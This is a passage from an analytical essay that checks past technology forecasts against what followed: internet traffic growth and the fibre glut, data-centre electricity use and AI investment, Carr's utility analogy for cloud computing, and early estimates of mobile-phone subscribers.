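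The estimate of 4,000 depends on two guesses, but the growth rate depends on them much less. If the public exchanges carried a steady share of the traffic, total traffic grew at the same rate as theirs, whatever the share was. Traffic through the exchanges roughly doubled each year from late 1996 to April 1998. In a November 1997 e-mail that Columbia University has put online, Vinton Cerf wrote that traffic on MCI's backbone was also growing by 100% a year, after 500% the year before.

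Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by 2^(365/100), or about 12.5, in one year. Over four years it multiplies traffic by nearly 25,000, compared with 16 for doubling every year. The table projects both growth rates from Odlyzko's estimate for December 1996 and compares the results with his later estimates for the American backbones, all in terabytes a month.

| December | Odlyzko's estimate | Doubling every year | Doubling every 100 days |
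|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 6,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 12,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 24,000 | 37 million |

Simple arithmetic was enough to reject the claim of 37 million terabytes a month, even without traffic data. The United States had at most 150 million internet users in 2000. To produce that much traffic, each would have had to receive about 770,000 bits a second, day and night, but most used modems that could receive at most 28,000.

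Odlyzko's figures up to 1994 come from full measurements, but he describes the later ones as extrapolations from limited evidence. They double so neatly partly because he assumed they would. Other evidence also suggests that traffic grew by well below 1,000% a year. The consulting firm RHK thought it was growing by 200% a year, twice Odlyzko's rate, and even that would have multiplied it by only 81 in four years. Cerf, who had moved to WorldCom when it bought MCI, told Dreazen in 2002 that growth was "never close to 1,000% per year".

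Coffman and Odlyzko also forecast that data would overtake voice on American long-distance networks around 2002. Long-distance calls came to about 40,000 terabytes a month in 1997 and were growing by 8% a year, which would bring them to 59,000 by 2002. Odlyzko estimated internet traffic in December 2002 at 80,000 to 140,000 terabytes a month, so the forecast seems to have been right.

### The fibre glut

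The length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, according to *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002). Over the same four years, engineers learned to send many colours of light down one strand at once, which raised each strand's capacity about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

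Fourfold seems too little when internet traffic alone had grown about 16-fold. But in 1997 the internet took up only 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Telephone calls took 45% and were growing by 10% a year, and private data lines took the other 45% and were growing by 40%:

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

If the 100-day claim had been true, the internet alone would have needed about 2,500 times the bandwidth of the entire 1997 network (0.10 × 25,000), far more than a 500-fold increase would have provided. Investors who believed the claim were therefore acting fairly sensibly. In fact, the fibre already in the ground in 1997 could in principle have carried all the traffic of 2001 many times over, once companies had fitted the new equipment to its ends.

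Odlyzko found a precedent in the British railway boom of the 1840s. Promoters hired "traffic takers" to estimate how much business a new line would get. One of them visited a town in Wiltshire on the day of its fair, counted the sheep, assumed the same number would be there every day of the year, and then doubled or tripled it to allow for growth. By his reckoning, traffic in sheep alone would have paid investors 15%.

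Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reports that companies around the world laid 100 million miles of fibre in the two years to June 2001, at a cost of $35 billion. Only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. By September 2002 the research firm TeleGeography put the share in use in the United States at 2.7%. These percentages exaggerate the waste, because digging a trench costs much more than the glass, so it makes sense to lay spare strands while the ground is open. A more serious problem was that much of the cable didn't reach anyone. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) found that it often stopped a few yards from the homes and offices it was meant to serve, because the companies had run out of money before they could build the "last mile".

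Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, concludes that the physical building of networks was not excessive. Hogendorn counted 19 national networks in 2001, but found that more than half of the new mileage consisted of swaps and leases, in which one company used a route that another had built. If only the routes that companies owned are counted, the market was about as concentrated as one with eight equal firms. However, the study measures miles of route, not strands of fibre, so it leaves open whether companies laid far too much cable along each route.

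### Who lost and who gained

Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years before Dreazen's article. A company whose traffic doubled in each of those years would have seen its revenue fall to 70% of the starting level after one year (2 × 0.35) and to 49% after two. It could forecast its traffic correctly, win its share of customers and still lose half its revenue, while its debts stayed the same.

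Many of the companies had borrowed heavily. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* puts the industry's debts at $650 billion, and European operators had paid large sums for 3G mobile licences. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after disclosing that it had hidden billions of dollars in costs. AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 avoided bankruptcy, so Hogendorn's claim that almost all of the 19 national networks were in bankruptcy that year is too strong. But Level 3's shares lost more than 95% of their value. Odlyzko later estimated that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere.

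The crash in internet companies' shares had begun earlier. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to recover. Odlyzko thought that the traffic claim had also contributed to the bubble in these shares, because no price seemed too high for the first company in a new market if the internet was growing 16-fold a year. But most new online services still took about ten years to spread widely, with the web as the main exception.

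Customers did much better than investors. Telecom companies' total revenue from services kept rising through the crash, as Odlyzko points out, while equipment makers' sales collapsed. According to Caslon, the OECD estimated that American companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for about $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. A buyer who had paid 13 cents on the dollar could charge very little for bandwidth and still make a profit.

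Odlyzko calculated that, at 2002 prices, carrying a broadband customer's long-distance traffic would cost about $3 a month, even if the customer used twice as much data as was then typical. Such low costs made it possible to offer video to millions of people. YouTube started in 2005, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. The gains took several years because telephone and cable companies first had to upgrade local lines.

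Odlyzko had measured the growth of the network better than almost anyone, but he was no better than others at predicting how people would use it. In the same 2002 talk, he predicted that people would download files and that streaming would remain a small part of the traffic. He also said that internet costs were no threat to the video rental chain Blockbuster, which was true at the time. Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010, and streaming video now makes up most internet traffic.

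### Half the power grid by 2009

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills also wrote, in a *Forbes* article called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", that web traffic was doubling every three months. They estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity and that all computing used 13%, and they thought it reasonable to project that computing would use half of the grid's power within ten years. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article with the arguments that followed.

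Much of their estimate depended on the figure they used for a single computer. They assumed that a PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts and that the average user was online for 12 hours a week, which they said came to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The correct total is 624 (1 kilowatt × 12 hours × 52 weeks), though they may have been allowing for heavier use in offices. Researchers at Berkeley Lab (2001), a US government laboratory in California, cite measurements of 135 watts for a PC with a monitor, which would reduce the total to 84 kilowatt-hours.

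Jonathan Koomey, who led the Berkeley group, estimated electricity use from the number, power and hours of use of every kind of office and network machine. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, put the total at about 3% of American electricity, including the power needed to make the machines. He also noted that national electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but by only 2.1% a year since, while the internet was taking off. This second argument is weaker because other things affect national sales, but it is hard to see how computing's demand for electricity could have been growing enormously without making sales grow faster.

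Both sides had sponsors with an interest in the answer. Mills was an adviser to the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of an association of coal users. The US Environmental Protection Agency paid for Koomey's rebuttal and ran a programme to make office equipment more efficient. A reader can set these interests aside, because anyone can measure a PC's power use with a cheap meter.

Huber and Mills's forecast was badly wrong. Data centres, the buildings that house the internet's servers, used about 2% of American electricity in 2010, according to slides from NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials. Home and office computers would add to that, but total American electricity sales rose by only about 9% between 1999 and 2009, too little to accommodate the demand Huber and Mills expected.

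*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), by Eric Masanet, Koomey and others, reported that the computing work done by data centres grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their power use rose by only about 6%. Data centres used 205 terawatt-hours (205 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2018, around 1% of the world's electricity. Servers had become more efficient, and companies had moved their computing from small server rooms to large data centres that needed much less power for cooling.

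Savings of this kind are limited. A data centre that uses as much power for cooling as for computing can halve its consumption by eliminating the cooling, but only once. Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date* reports that Masanet's team warned governments and companies not to become complacent.

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than twice the 2018 figure, although the two estimates use different methods. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that their demand would roughly double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The projection comes from the IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), which is based on governments' existing and announced policies. Demand would have to grow by about 16% a year to reach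 that level, compared with about 13% a year from 2018 to 2025.

This forecast is much more modest than the one in *Forbes*. It would bring data centres to about 3% of the world's electricity, and the IEA starts from a far better estimate of present use. It could still be too high, because developers often ask several power companies to supply the same project. Adding up their requests exaggerates demand, much as UUNET's capacity exaggerated its traffic. The forecast could also be too low if people use much more AI than the agency expects. Anyone who distrusted all such forecasts after the failure of 1999 would have missed the doubling since 2018.

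Mills still makes forecasts, and in April 2025 told a committee of Congress that conventional computing accounted for "well over 90 percent" of the expected rise in power demand and AI for little of it (Mills, 2025). The IEA attributes about three quarters of the increase in data centres' demand to AI. Mills may have been counting different facilities, but the two views imply very different outcomes for power demand if the AI boom ended.

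### AI spending and the dot-com boom

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez proposes a theory of why new technologies so often ruin their first investors. She describes five technological revolutions since 1771, each with two main periods. During *installation*, investors pay for new infrastructure and many competing companies, until share prices rise far above what profits justify and then crash. During *deployment*, other businesses use the infrastructure left by the boom, governments adapt their laws and institutions, and the benefits spread through the economy. The British railways and the fibre networks both followed this pattern.

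AI is harder to place in the scheme. Perez has argued that it is part of the computer revolution, which began in 1971, rather than a new revolution. If so, it should be arriving during deployment, when the theory does not predict another great speculative boom. If AI is a new revolution, a crash probably lies ahead. The theory's dates are also flexible, since Perez later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of a single turning point. Because the theory rests on only five cases and can be fitted to them so freely, it is better at explaining past booms than at predicting the end of the present one.

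Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested about $400 billion in 2025, much of it in AI, and early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ended 2025 with revenue of about $20 billion a year. Comparing these figures overstates the gap between spending and revenue, because the four companies also earn money from AI through advertising and cloud services. But few people would claim that income from AI yet covers the investment. About 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week by October 2025, and more than a billion now use AI of some kind.

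EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) lists several ways the boom could go wrong. The technology could disappoint, as railways did at first. It could also succeed without making its developers a profit, if competing models become so alike that customers buy the cheapest. American share prices were close to their dot-com peak relative to companies' past earnings, and surveys suggested that most businesses were not yet getting meaningful returns from AI. AI models have improved a great deal since those 2025 surveys, so the surveys are poor evidence of what businesses can gain from AI now.

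The telecom crash suggests a stronger argument for expecting losses, one that applies even if AI meets expectations. Better equipment multiplied the capacity of each strand of fibre by 100 and made most of the new strands unnecessary. Better chips and more efficient programs could make data centres unnecessary in the same way if demand grows more slowly than efficiency. Unused data centres would also be worth less than unused fibre. Fibre from 1999 still works, but a chip from 2025 may be obsolete by 2030, so later users would get buildings and power connections but little useful computing.

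However, AI companies are using what they build. Most of the fibre was unused in 2001, whereas the large cloud companies told investors throughout 2025 that customers wanted more computing than they could supply. The cloud companies also paid for most of their investment out of profits, although their borrowing has increased. Many of the fibre companies that failed had little profit and large debts. These differences make a sudden wave of bankruptcies among the biggest spenders unlikely.

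The current shortage doesn't rule out a glut. Internet backbone capacity was short in the mid-1990s too, and engineers told Odlyzko that a lack of equipment was one reason traffic growth slowed in 1997. The glut came within four years. WorldCom also had a great many orders, but they came from internet providers, many of which were spending investors' money and expecting growth that never came. Some of the demand for AI chips likewise comes from young companies spending investors' money. What end customers pay for AI, and whether they keep paying, is therefore better evidence of lasting demand than chip orders are.

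Investors who pay too much for a company's shares may do badly even if its sales grow rapidly. Cisco, the leading maker of the routers that direct internet traffic, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. It survived the crash, and its yearly sales have since tripled, but its share price did not return to its 2000 peak until December 2025.

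## Cloud computing and the comparison with the electric grid

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over the internet from a company that runs large data centres. In 2005, Nicholas Carr, an American business writer, predicted its rise by comparing companies' own data centres with the generators that factories once ran. His forecast depends heavily on this analogy, and he set out each step of it, so readers can check which parts proved correct.

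### McCarthy's public utility

The idea of selling computing as a public service is much older. At the MIT centennial in 1961, John McCarthy, later a critic of *Future Shock*, said that computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", like the telephone system. MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011) quotes a longer passage in which he adds that subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used, and that some might sell services to others. *Fifty years of seconds* (2011), a blog post about the lecture, calls the lecture the first public mention of time-sharing, in which many people use one large computer at once.

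Martin Greenberger, the MIT professor who edited the published lectures, compared computing with electricity instead in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964). Both could serve almost any purpose, but he found three differences. Using a computer was much harder than plugging in a lamp. Electrical appliances had their functions built in, whereas a general-purpose computer did nearly all the work itself. Electricity was much the same everywhere, while computation depended on what each user told the machine to do. He still expected an "information utility" to be as commonplace as the telephone by 2000, and thought one or two giant firms would probably dominate the industry if private companies ran it. His candidates included computer makers and big users of computers, as Amazon later was.

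*Utility computing*, or paying for computing by use from central plants, then lost ground for decades. Companies sold time-sharing in the 1960s and 1970s, but small computers became so cheap that customers bought their own. Ware (1967), in *The Computer in Your Future*, had expected both that computing power would be as available as telephone service and that computers would be small and inexpensive, but the spread of small computers held back the shared service. McCarthy's prediction would have looked right in about 1970, wrong in 1990 and right again in 2015. Electricity generation moved to central plants once and mostly stayed there for the rest of the century.

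McCarthy's idea and cloud computing are commercially the same, since in both the customer pays by use for somebody else's computer. Errata Security's *Cloud Computing is a Commodity, not a Utility* (2011) denies McCarthy any credit for the cloud because of a difference in engineering: he had in mind sharing one mainframe, while Amazon rents out thousands of machines.

### Carr's argument, step by step

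Carr argued in "IT Doesn't Matter", a 2003 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, that information technology (IT) had become so widely available that it no longer gave most companies an advantage over their rivals. He saw spending too much on it as the main risk. MIT Technology Review's *The Digital Utility* (2008) reports that Microsoft's Steve Ballmer answered "hogwash", and that Bob Metcalfe complained that the article wouldn't "stay debunked".

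If computing was an ordinary cost, companies would want it as cheaply as possible, and the history of electricity suggested how they would get it. Carr told that history in "The End of Corporate Computing" (2005), which he reprinted on his blog for its tenth anniversary (Carr, 2015).

Around 1880, small power stations could send current only about a mile, and they charged high prices. A factory that wanted electricity for its machines had to generate its own. By 1902 the United States had 50,000 private generating plants and only 3,600 central stations. Yet by 1900 engineers had developed huge turbines, which produced power more cheaply, and alternating current, which could travel long distances. Samuel Insull, a former adviser to Edison, used both in Chicago. He bought up small stations, installed 5,000-kilowatt generators, metered his customers and cut prices for the largest. Because different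 customers needed power at different times, his generators stood idle less than a factory's own. Utilities' share of American electricity production rose from 40% in 1907 to 70% in 1920 and 80% in 1930.

Carr thought corporate computing in 2005 had reached the stage electricity had reached in about 1900. He called both *general-purpose technologies*, a term economists use for technologies that spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Every company was buying much the same equipment, hiring the same kinds of specialist and leaving most of its capacity idle. In one study of six corporate data centres, most of the 1,000 servers used only 10% to 35% of their processing power. Carr expected central suppliers to undercut private data centres now that fast fibre-optic networks could do the job of power lines. Companies would eventually have to switch because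 their rivals had.

The analogy was less useful for predicting which companies would succeed. Carr listed IBM, Hewlett-Packard (HP) and Sun Microsystems first among the likely suppliers, then specialised hosting firms, then "Internet innovators like Google and even Amazon.com". Amazon launched its main cloud services in 2006 and has led the market since. Oracle bought Sun in 2010, and HP closed its public cloud in 2016. Carr named Microsoft among the companies that utility computing might gravely threaten, but it is now the second-largest cloud supplier.

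### How much sharing saves

A simple example shows why shared computers can be cheaper. Suppose each of 100 small firms needs 20 servers on average, but its needs vary with a standard deviation of 20. To be almost sure of coping with busy periods, each firm buys enough for the average plus three standard deviations:

20 + 3 × 20 = 80 servers

It therefore uses a quarter of what it owns, which is within the range Carr reported. Now suppose one supplier serves all 100 firms, and their busy periods are unrelated. Average demand adds up to 2,000 servers, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of firms, to 20 × √100 = 200:

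2,000 + 3 × 200 = 2,600 servers

The firms would have bought 8,000 servers between them, so the supplier needs about a third as many. But if 100 large companies, each as big as this supplier, pooled their computing, they would need 206,000 servers instead of 260,000, a saving of only 21%. The data storage blog StorageMojo likewise saw little advantage in the cloud for the largest companies and more for small or fast-growing ones. Savings also shrink when customers are all busy at once, as shops are in December.

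Armbrust and colleagues at Berkeley (2010) found that very large data centres also cut the costs of electricity, bandwidth, operations, software and hardware by a factor of five to seven.

### The doubters

In September 2008, Larry Ellison, who ran the database company Oracle, attacked cloud computing as a fashion. He said that companies had redefined the term to include everything they already did, and Boulton (2008), in *Oracle CEO Larry Ellison Spits on Cloud Computing Hype*, agreed that many were relabelling old products. Ellison also questioned the economics. "Who makes money in cloud computing?" he asked analysts, in remarks that the blog post *Oracle CEO Ellison* (2008) excerpts from the *Wall Street Journal*. He said that Amazon could sensibly rent out spare capacity, but that building a data centre for the purpose would be unprofitable, and that Salesforce, which rented out software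 online, barely made any money.

By 2015 Amazon's cloud business was bringing in $8 billion a year, with a profit margin of 21%. Ellison had made Stoll's mistake of treating an early weakness as permanent, though he never acted fully on his scepticism. Oracle licensed its software to run on Amazon's cloud in the same week as his speech. According to Fortune's *Oracle learning to love the cloud* (2011), he had also invested early in the cloud pioneers Salesforce and NetSuite. Clancy's *Ellison* (2014) reports that he was by then calling the cloud an "inflection point" for Oracle.

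The consulting firm McKinsey made a more careful case in April 2009. It estimated that a large company would pay $366 a month for a unit of computing on Amazon's service, compared with $150 in its own data centre. McKinsey advised such companies to instead use virtualisation software, which lets one physical server do the work of several. Carr regarded virtualisation as a step towards the cloud, but it also weakened his argument, because a company could now put its own idle servers to work. HP and IBM were both saving money without giving up their own data centres. Carr (2008) notes in *IT in 2018* that HP was replacing 85 data centres with six and that IBM had gone from 155 to seven.

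In 2009 the analyst Gordon Haff responded to Carr's book *The Big Switch* (2008) with an article called "There is no 'Big Switch' for cloud computing". He doubted that a company with a large data centre was at much of a disadvantage, and distinguished a gradual increase in outsourcing from the fundamental economic change that Carr described. Haff quotes and extends the article in *What we got wrong about the cloud* (2025). HPCwire's *The Cloud Computing Revolution Will Not Be Televised* (2009) also rejected the idea of a sudden move. Carr was closer to his critics on speed than they thought, since he had written in *IT in 2018* that the change would proceed "slowly and rationally".

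He may have been wrong about the cause of the delay. In 2005 he expected managers' attitudes to be the biggest obstacle, but Data Center Dialog (2009) reports that attitudes changed dramatically within 14 months of the book's publication. Companies still took many more years to move their systems. Old software that was hard to move probably delayed them more than disbelief did.

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objected to the cloud on other grounds. He argues in *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* that people can control a program someone else wrote, if its licence gives them the freedom to change it, but "can never have control over a service someone else runs". In an earlier version in Boston Review, he explains that users of such a service must send their data to someone else's server and don't get a copy of the program. The cloud's later popularity doesn't refute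 him, because he was warning people against using it.

### Testing the analogy

Economies of scale give large suppliers lower costs, but their customers receive only part of the saving. Regulators limited what American electric utilities could charge, whereas cloud companies set their own prices, and Amazon's cloud division kept more than a third of its revenue as operating profit in 2024. Whether renting is cheaper also depends on which costs a customer counts. *The Cloud Imperative* priced an e-mail system for 50 employees at $3,250 to buy and $6,000 a year to rent. It still recommended renting because an owner must also pay someone to run the server, but renting saves money only if the company then spends less on staff.

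According to Haff, the claim that the cloud is cheaper "often rings hollow", especially for predictable work. The server example helps explain why, since a firm whose demand hardly varies has few idle machines and so gains little by sharing.

Electricity is a standard product, so a kettle works equally well on any local supplier's current. The consultant Bernard Golden, who admitted in CIO's *Cloud Mea Culpa* that Carr had been right about the trend, thought the analogy between computing and electricity failed on this point. The basics of electricity settled so early that a light bulb in Livermore, California, has burned for a century, while computing has changed its basic design several times in fifty years. Early projects such as Deltacloud tried to hide the differences between cloud suppliers, but the suppliers kept adding their own databases and tools.

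Cloud services are not standardized, so a company that leaves Amazon may have to rewrite its programs. Enthusiasts once expected "cloudbursting", in which work would move automatically from one cloud to another as demand or prices changed. Haff called this impractical in 2011, and it remains rare because large amounts of data take time to move and suppliers often charge for sending it out. The UK's competition regulator found in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier each year. A European Union law will ban switching charges from January 2027, but companies that switch may still have to rewrite their programs.

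Some doubters expected slow, expensive networks to keep computing close to its users. A StorageMojo post concluded from the cost of networks that "real computing will remain local", but bandwidth became cheaper than the post implied, partly because of the fibre glut. Location still matters, though. Factories and shops often process sensor data on site because sending all of it away is slow or costly. Governments and companies also want sensitive data kept under their own country's laws. In February 2026, Gartner forecast that spending on "sovereign" cloud infrastructure, which is meant to guarantee this, would reach $80 billion that year.

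An electricity company learns little about its customers from the current it sells them. In a blog post marking the tenth anniversary of his book *The Big Switch*, Carr (2018) says he began the book believing that central computing would democratise computing power, as the grid had made electricity cheap for everyone. While writing it, he realised that data "is fundamentally different from electric current", and that whoever owned the servers would also control the information on them. The second half of the book therefore warned about surveillance and about a few companies collecting most of the profits.

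In 2015 a reader told Carr that rooftop solar panels were starting to decentralise electricity again and that computing would follow. Carr replied that information becomes more valuable when people can share it easily, so Facebook and Salesforce attract users by holding everyone's data in one place. A solar panel owner gives up no such benefit by leaving the grid. This difference weakens the analogy with electricity but makes Carr's forecast of centralised computing more likely to come true. Slee (2008), reviewing Carr's book in *The Big Switch*, had already accepted the trend towards centralisation but thought its causes were different from those in electricity.

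Carr's forecast therefore came true partly for reasons his analogy left out. Start-ups and small firms did adopt the cloud early, which fits his account of small printing shops buying power before the big factories did. But people put their photographs on Facebook for reasons other than saving money on servers.

### Carr's forecast for 2018

In *IT in 2018* Carr gave his prediction a date and some detail.

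| Forecast for 2018 | What happened | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| About six global suppliers, with smaller regional ones, serve most businesses | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and IBM led the market | Right | Right |
| Companies combine rented computing with their own | Most large companies did | Right | Right |
| A small squad of architects replaces most IT staff | The US had about 340,000 network and systems administrators in 2008 and 380,000 in 2018 | Wrong | Wrong |
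| Employees' whole desktop runs centrally, on whatever device they have | Many programs moved online, but most desktops did not | Wrong | Partly right |
| Companies rarely buy PCs for employees | Most still did | Wrong | Wrong |

Carr was right about the structure of the industry and mostly wrong about offices and jobs. *The Digital Utility* made the same mistake about jobs, predicting that many IT managers would probably "lose their livelihoods". The prediction was sensible, since Google's main data centre in Oregon employed only about 200 people. But as computing became cheaper, companies used much more of it, and they needed staff to set up and maintain what they rented.

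### The analysts' numbers

In January 2010 Gartner predicted that by 2012 a fifth of businesses would own no IT assets, because companies would rent their computing and employees would bring their own laptops. Nobody seems to have counted such businesses, and a sole trader with a personal laptop might already have qualified. For companies with offices and staff, the forecast was surely wrong. Datamation quotes a later Gartner estimate that only about 17% of spending in the main business computing markets had shifted to the cloud by 2016, and a company that had shifted only part of its spending would still own IT assets.

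The research firm Forrester made the opposite error. In 2011 it forecast that the public cloud, meaning services open to any paying customer, would be worth $159.3 billion in 2020. Datamation said in 2017 that the market had already passed that figure, citing Gartner's estimate of $219.6 billion for 2016. But about $90 billion of Gartner's total was online advertising, which few people would call cloud computing. Without it, the 2016 market was about $130 billion, still below Forrester's forecast for 2020. Gartner later put 2020 spending, excluding advertising, at about $270 billion, so Forrester's forecast was about 40% too low.

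Forrester did worse at predicting a single year. In a review of its ten predictions for 2011, it marked four correct, five incomplete and one wrong. It called one of the correct predictions, that common cloud standards would still not exist, a "layup". The wrong one, the only one with a number in its heading, was that private clouds run by outside firms would outnumber those run in-house by three to one. Forrester concluded that markets move more slowly than anyone would like. It had expected too much of 2011 and too little of 2020, which fits Amara's law well, though it is only one case.

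Some forecasters had products to sell. Wyse made thin clients, simple terminals that depend on a central server. Its marketing chief, Jeff McNaught, told Datamation in 2011 that 90% of people used PCs for their computing and 10% used alternatives such as thin clients. He expected the ratio to reverse in less than ten years, but thin clients remained a niche product.

### The Pew question about 2020

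For Pew Research Center's *The future of cloud computing* (2010), 895 internet experts and users chose between two descriptions of 2020. In the first, most people would work in internet-based applications such as Google Docs and on smartphones, and developers would write mainly for those. In the second, most people would still work with software running on a PC, and the most innovative programs would be written for PCs. Of the respondents, 71% chose the first and 27% chose the second.

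The majority was right about developers, who turned mainly to the web and phones. It was probably wrong about work, because in 2020 most office workers still used a PC, often with Word or Excel installed, even when they stored their files online. PC sales rose that year as the pandemic sent people home. Because the statement joins several claims, a strict scorer would mark it wrong, though a lenient one would give credit for predicting the direction of change.

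The percentages are a poor measure of what the respondents believed. Pew Research Center warned that the sample was not random and that the questions were meant to draw out comments rather than produce a forecast. In the published comments, Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher, said he had picked the PC even though he thought the cloud would be pervasive by 2020, and David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, answered "both".

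Several of the comments were better forecasts than either statement. Peter Norvig of Google described asking his teenage daughter which files had been on her broken computer and which on the web. The question made little sense to her because she thought about homework and music, not where her files were. He predicted that most people would think this way by 2020, but that tasks such as editing high-definition video would stay on local machines. Other comments predicted far too little change or far too much. Craig Partridge, chief scientist at the research company BBN, expected people to "just barely be using clouds by 2020", while the consultant Louis Naugès expected Google's Chrome OS or something like it to be on 95% of devices used to go online.

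### The cloud in 2025 and 2026

Amazon's cloud division had sales of about $129 billion in 2025, about 16 times as much as when Carr looked back in 2015. The research firm Synergy estimated that customers worldwide spent $107 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon had 29% of that market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The market is somewhat less concentrated than Greenberger expected, but three companies now provide most of a service that much of the economy depends on. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, games and messaging services in many countries. Customers mostly stayed in the cloud, although one of Pew's respondents had predicted that a cloud catastrophe would send important work back to dedicated machines.

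Synergy also estimated in 2025 that companies' own premises held 34% of the world's data-centre capacity, down from 56% six years earlier. The fall resembles the decline of the private generator, but it overstates how much work companies have handed over, because the giant data centres also run search engines, social networks and other services that would never have run in a corporate data centre.

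In a 2025 survey by the software company Flexera, organisations said they had moved about a fifth of their cloud work back out of the cloud, though new cloud projects more than made up for it. Haff thinks that reports of a mass return are probably exaggerated, but that many organisations now choose more carefully what to run where. The software firm 37signals bought its own servers and reported in 2024 that its yearly cloud bill had fallen from $3.2 million to $1.3 million. Its demand was steady and predictable, so it had been paying for flexibility it rarely used.

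## Mobile phones, smartphones and what experts expected of 2020

Forrester underestimated the cloud, but the best-known forecast about mobile phones was too low by a factor of more than 100. Twenty years later, the phone companies overestimated instead, and the mistake was very expensive.

### The 900,000 subscribers

In the usual account, AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, asked the consulting firm McKinsey around 1980 how many Americans would have mobile phones by 2000, and gave up on the business when McKinsey answered 900,000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives this account without a source, and The Daily Beast (2013) takes it from *The Firm*, Duff McDonald's book about McKinsey. According to the FCC, the American communications regulator, the United States had 109.5 million mobile subscribers at the end of 2000, about 122 times the reported forecast.

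The number is better documented than McKinsey's part in it. In the mid-1990s the marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia attributed it to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. An unsigned company history, WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, reports that the cable television owner Craig McCaw found it in 1981 in a document AT&T had filed with the FCC. The Economist named McKinsey in 1999, but gave 900,000 as the market for the whole world. None of these accounts cites a McKinsey report. McKinsey may have done the work that AT&T filed, in which case every version is partly true, but it is safer to call the number an AT&T forecast.

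The end of the story is also doubtful. AT&T lost its cellular licences when the government broke up the company in 1984, but Gregson, in *Breaking Ma Bell*, calls the reasons "urban legend" and lists three possibilities. AT&T may have believed the low forecasts, preferred to prepare for competition elsewhere, or assumed that the government would not let it keep the licences. Michael Altschul, who worked on the government's case, recalled that the settlement did not mention cellular. When a reporter asked about it at the press conference, AT&T's executives conferred on the spot and then gave an answer. A company that expected 100 million customers would hardly have decided the matter that way, so low expectations, whatever their source, probably played some part.

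Like AT&T, Motorola underestimated demand. In 1980 the company, whose engineer Marty Cooper had invented the handheld mobile phone, projected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets by 2000. Time's *Shocker* puts the error at 400-fold, but it compares the projection for those ten markets with the total for the whole country. If a quarter of all subscribers lived in those markets, the projection was about 130 times too low. In 1984 Donald Porter, a marketing director at a smaller telephone company, predicted "over 2 million" subscribers by the end of the century, which RCR Wireless' *25 YEARS* (2008) says seemed boastful at the time. His prediction was technically correct, but the actual number was far higher.

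### Price, size and coverage

In 1983 a mobile phone cost about $3,000, was the size and weight of a brick, and came with a bill of more than $100 a month. A forecaster who assumed that none of this would change would have expected the customers to be mainly business people who worked from their cars. An estimate of 900,000 users, or about one American in 300, was a sensible guess for that market. Leinster (1984), writing in *Fortune*, described the whole industry as "phones in cars".

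Mobile phones became cheaper and lighter, and coverage grew. Sheth and Sisodia report that a handheld phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s and that the cheapest cost less than $100 ten years later, a fall of about 31% a year. Operators gave many phones away to win contracts. The average monthly bill fell from $197 in 1985 to about $70, partly because people who made less use of their phones were joining. A typical phone lost more than half its weight between 1992 and 1994. According to Gregson's *Cellular licenses*, the industry at first expected cellular service to be profitable only in the 40 largest markets, but by June 1992 at least one operator served each of the 734 areas into which the FCC had divided the country.

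Errors about price, size and coverage multiply. Suppose lower prices bring in ten times as many buyers, pocket-sized phones four times as many again, and national coverage three times as many again:

10 × 4 × 3 = 120

These factors are invented, but they show how a forecaster can be wrong by more than 100-fold without making a single absurd assumption. The changes also reinforced one another, because new customers paid for new masts, and larger production runs made phones cheaper.

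Early orders suggested that the forecast was too low. Ameritech, the first operator in Chicago, expected at most 10,000 customers in its first year and took at least 4,000 orders within about a week. The country reached a million subscribers in October 1987, so it reached AT&T's forecast for 2000 about 13 years early. Leinster expected nearly a million subscribers by 1990, but there were about 5 million that year.

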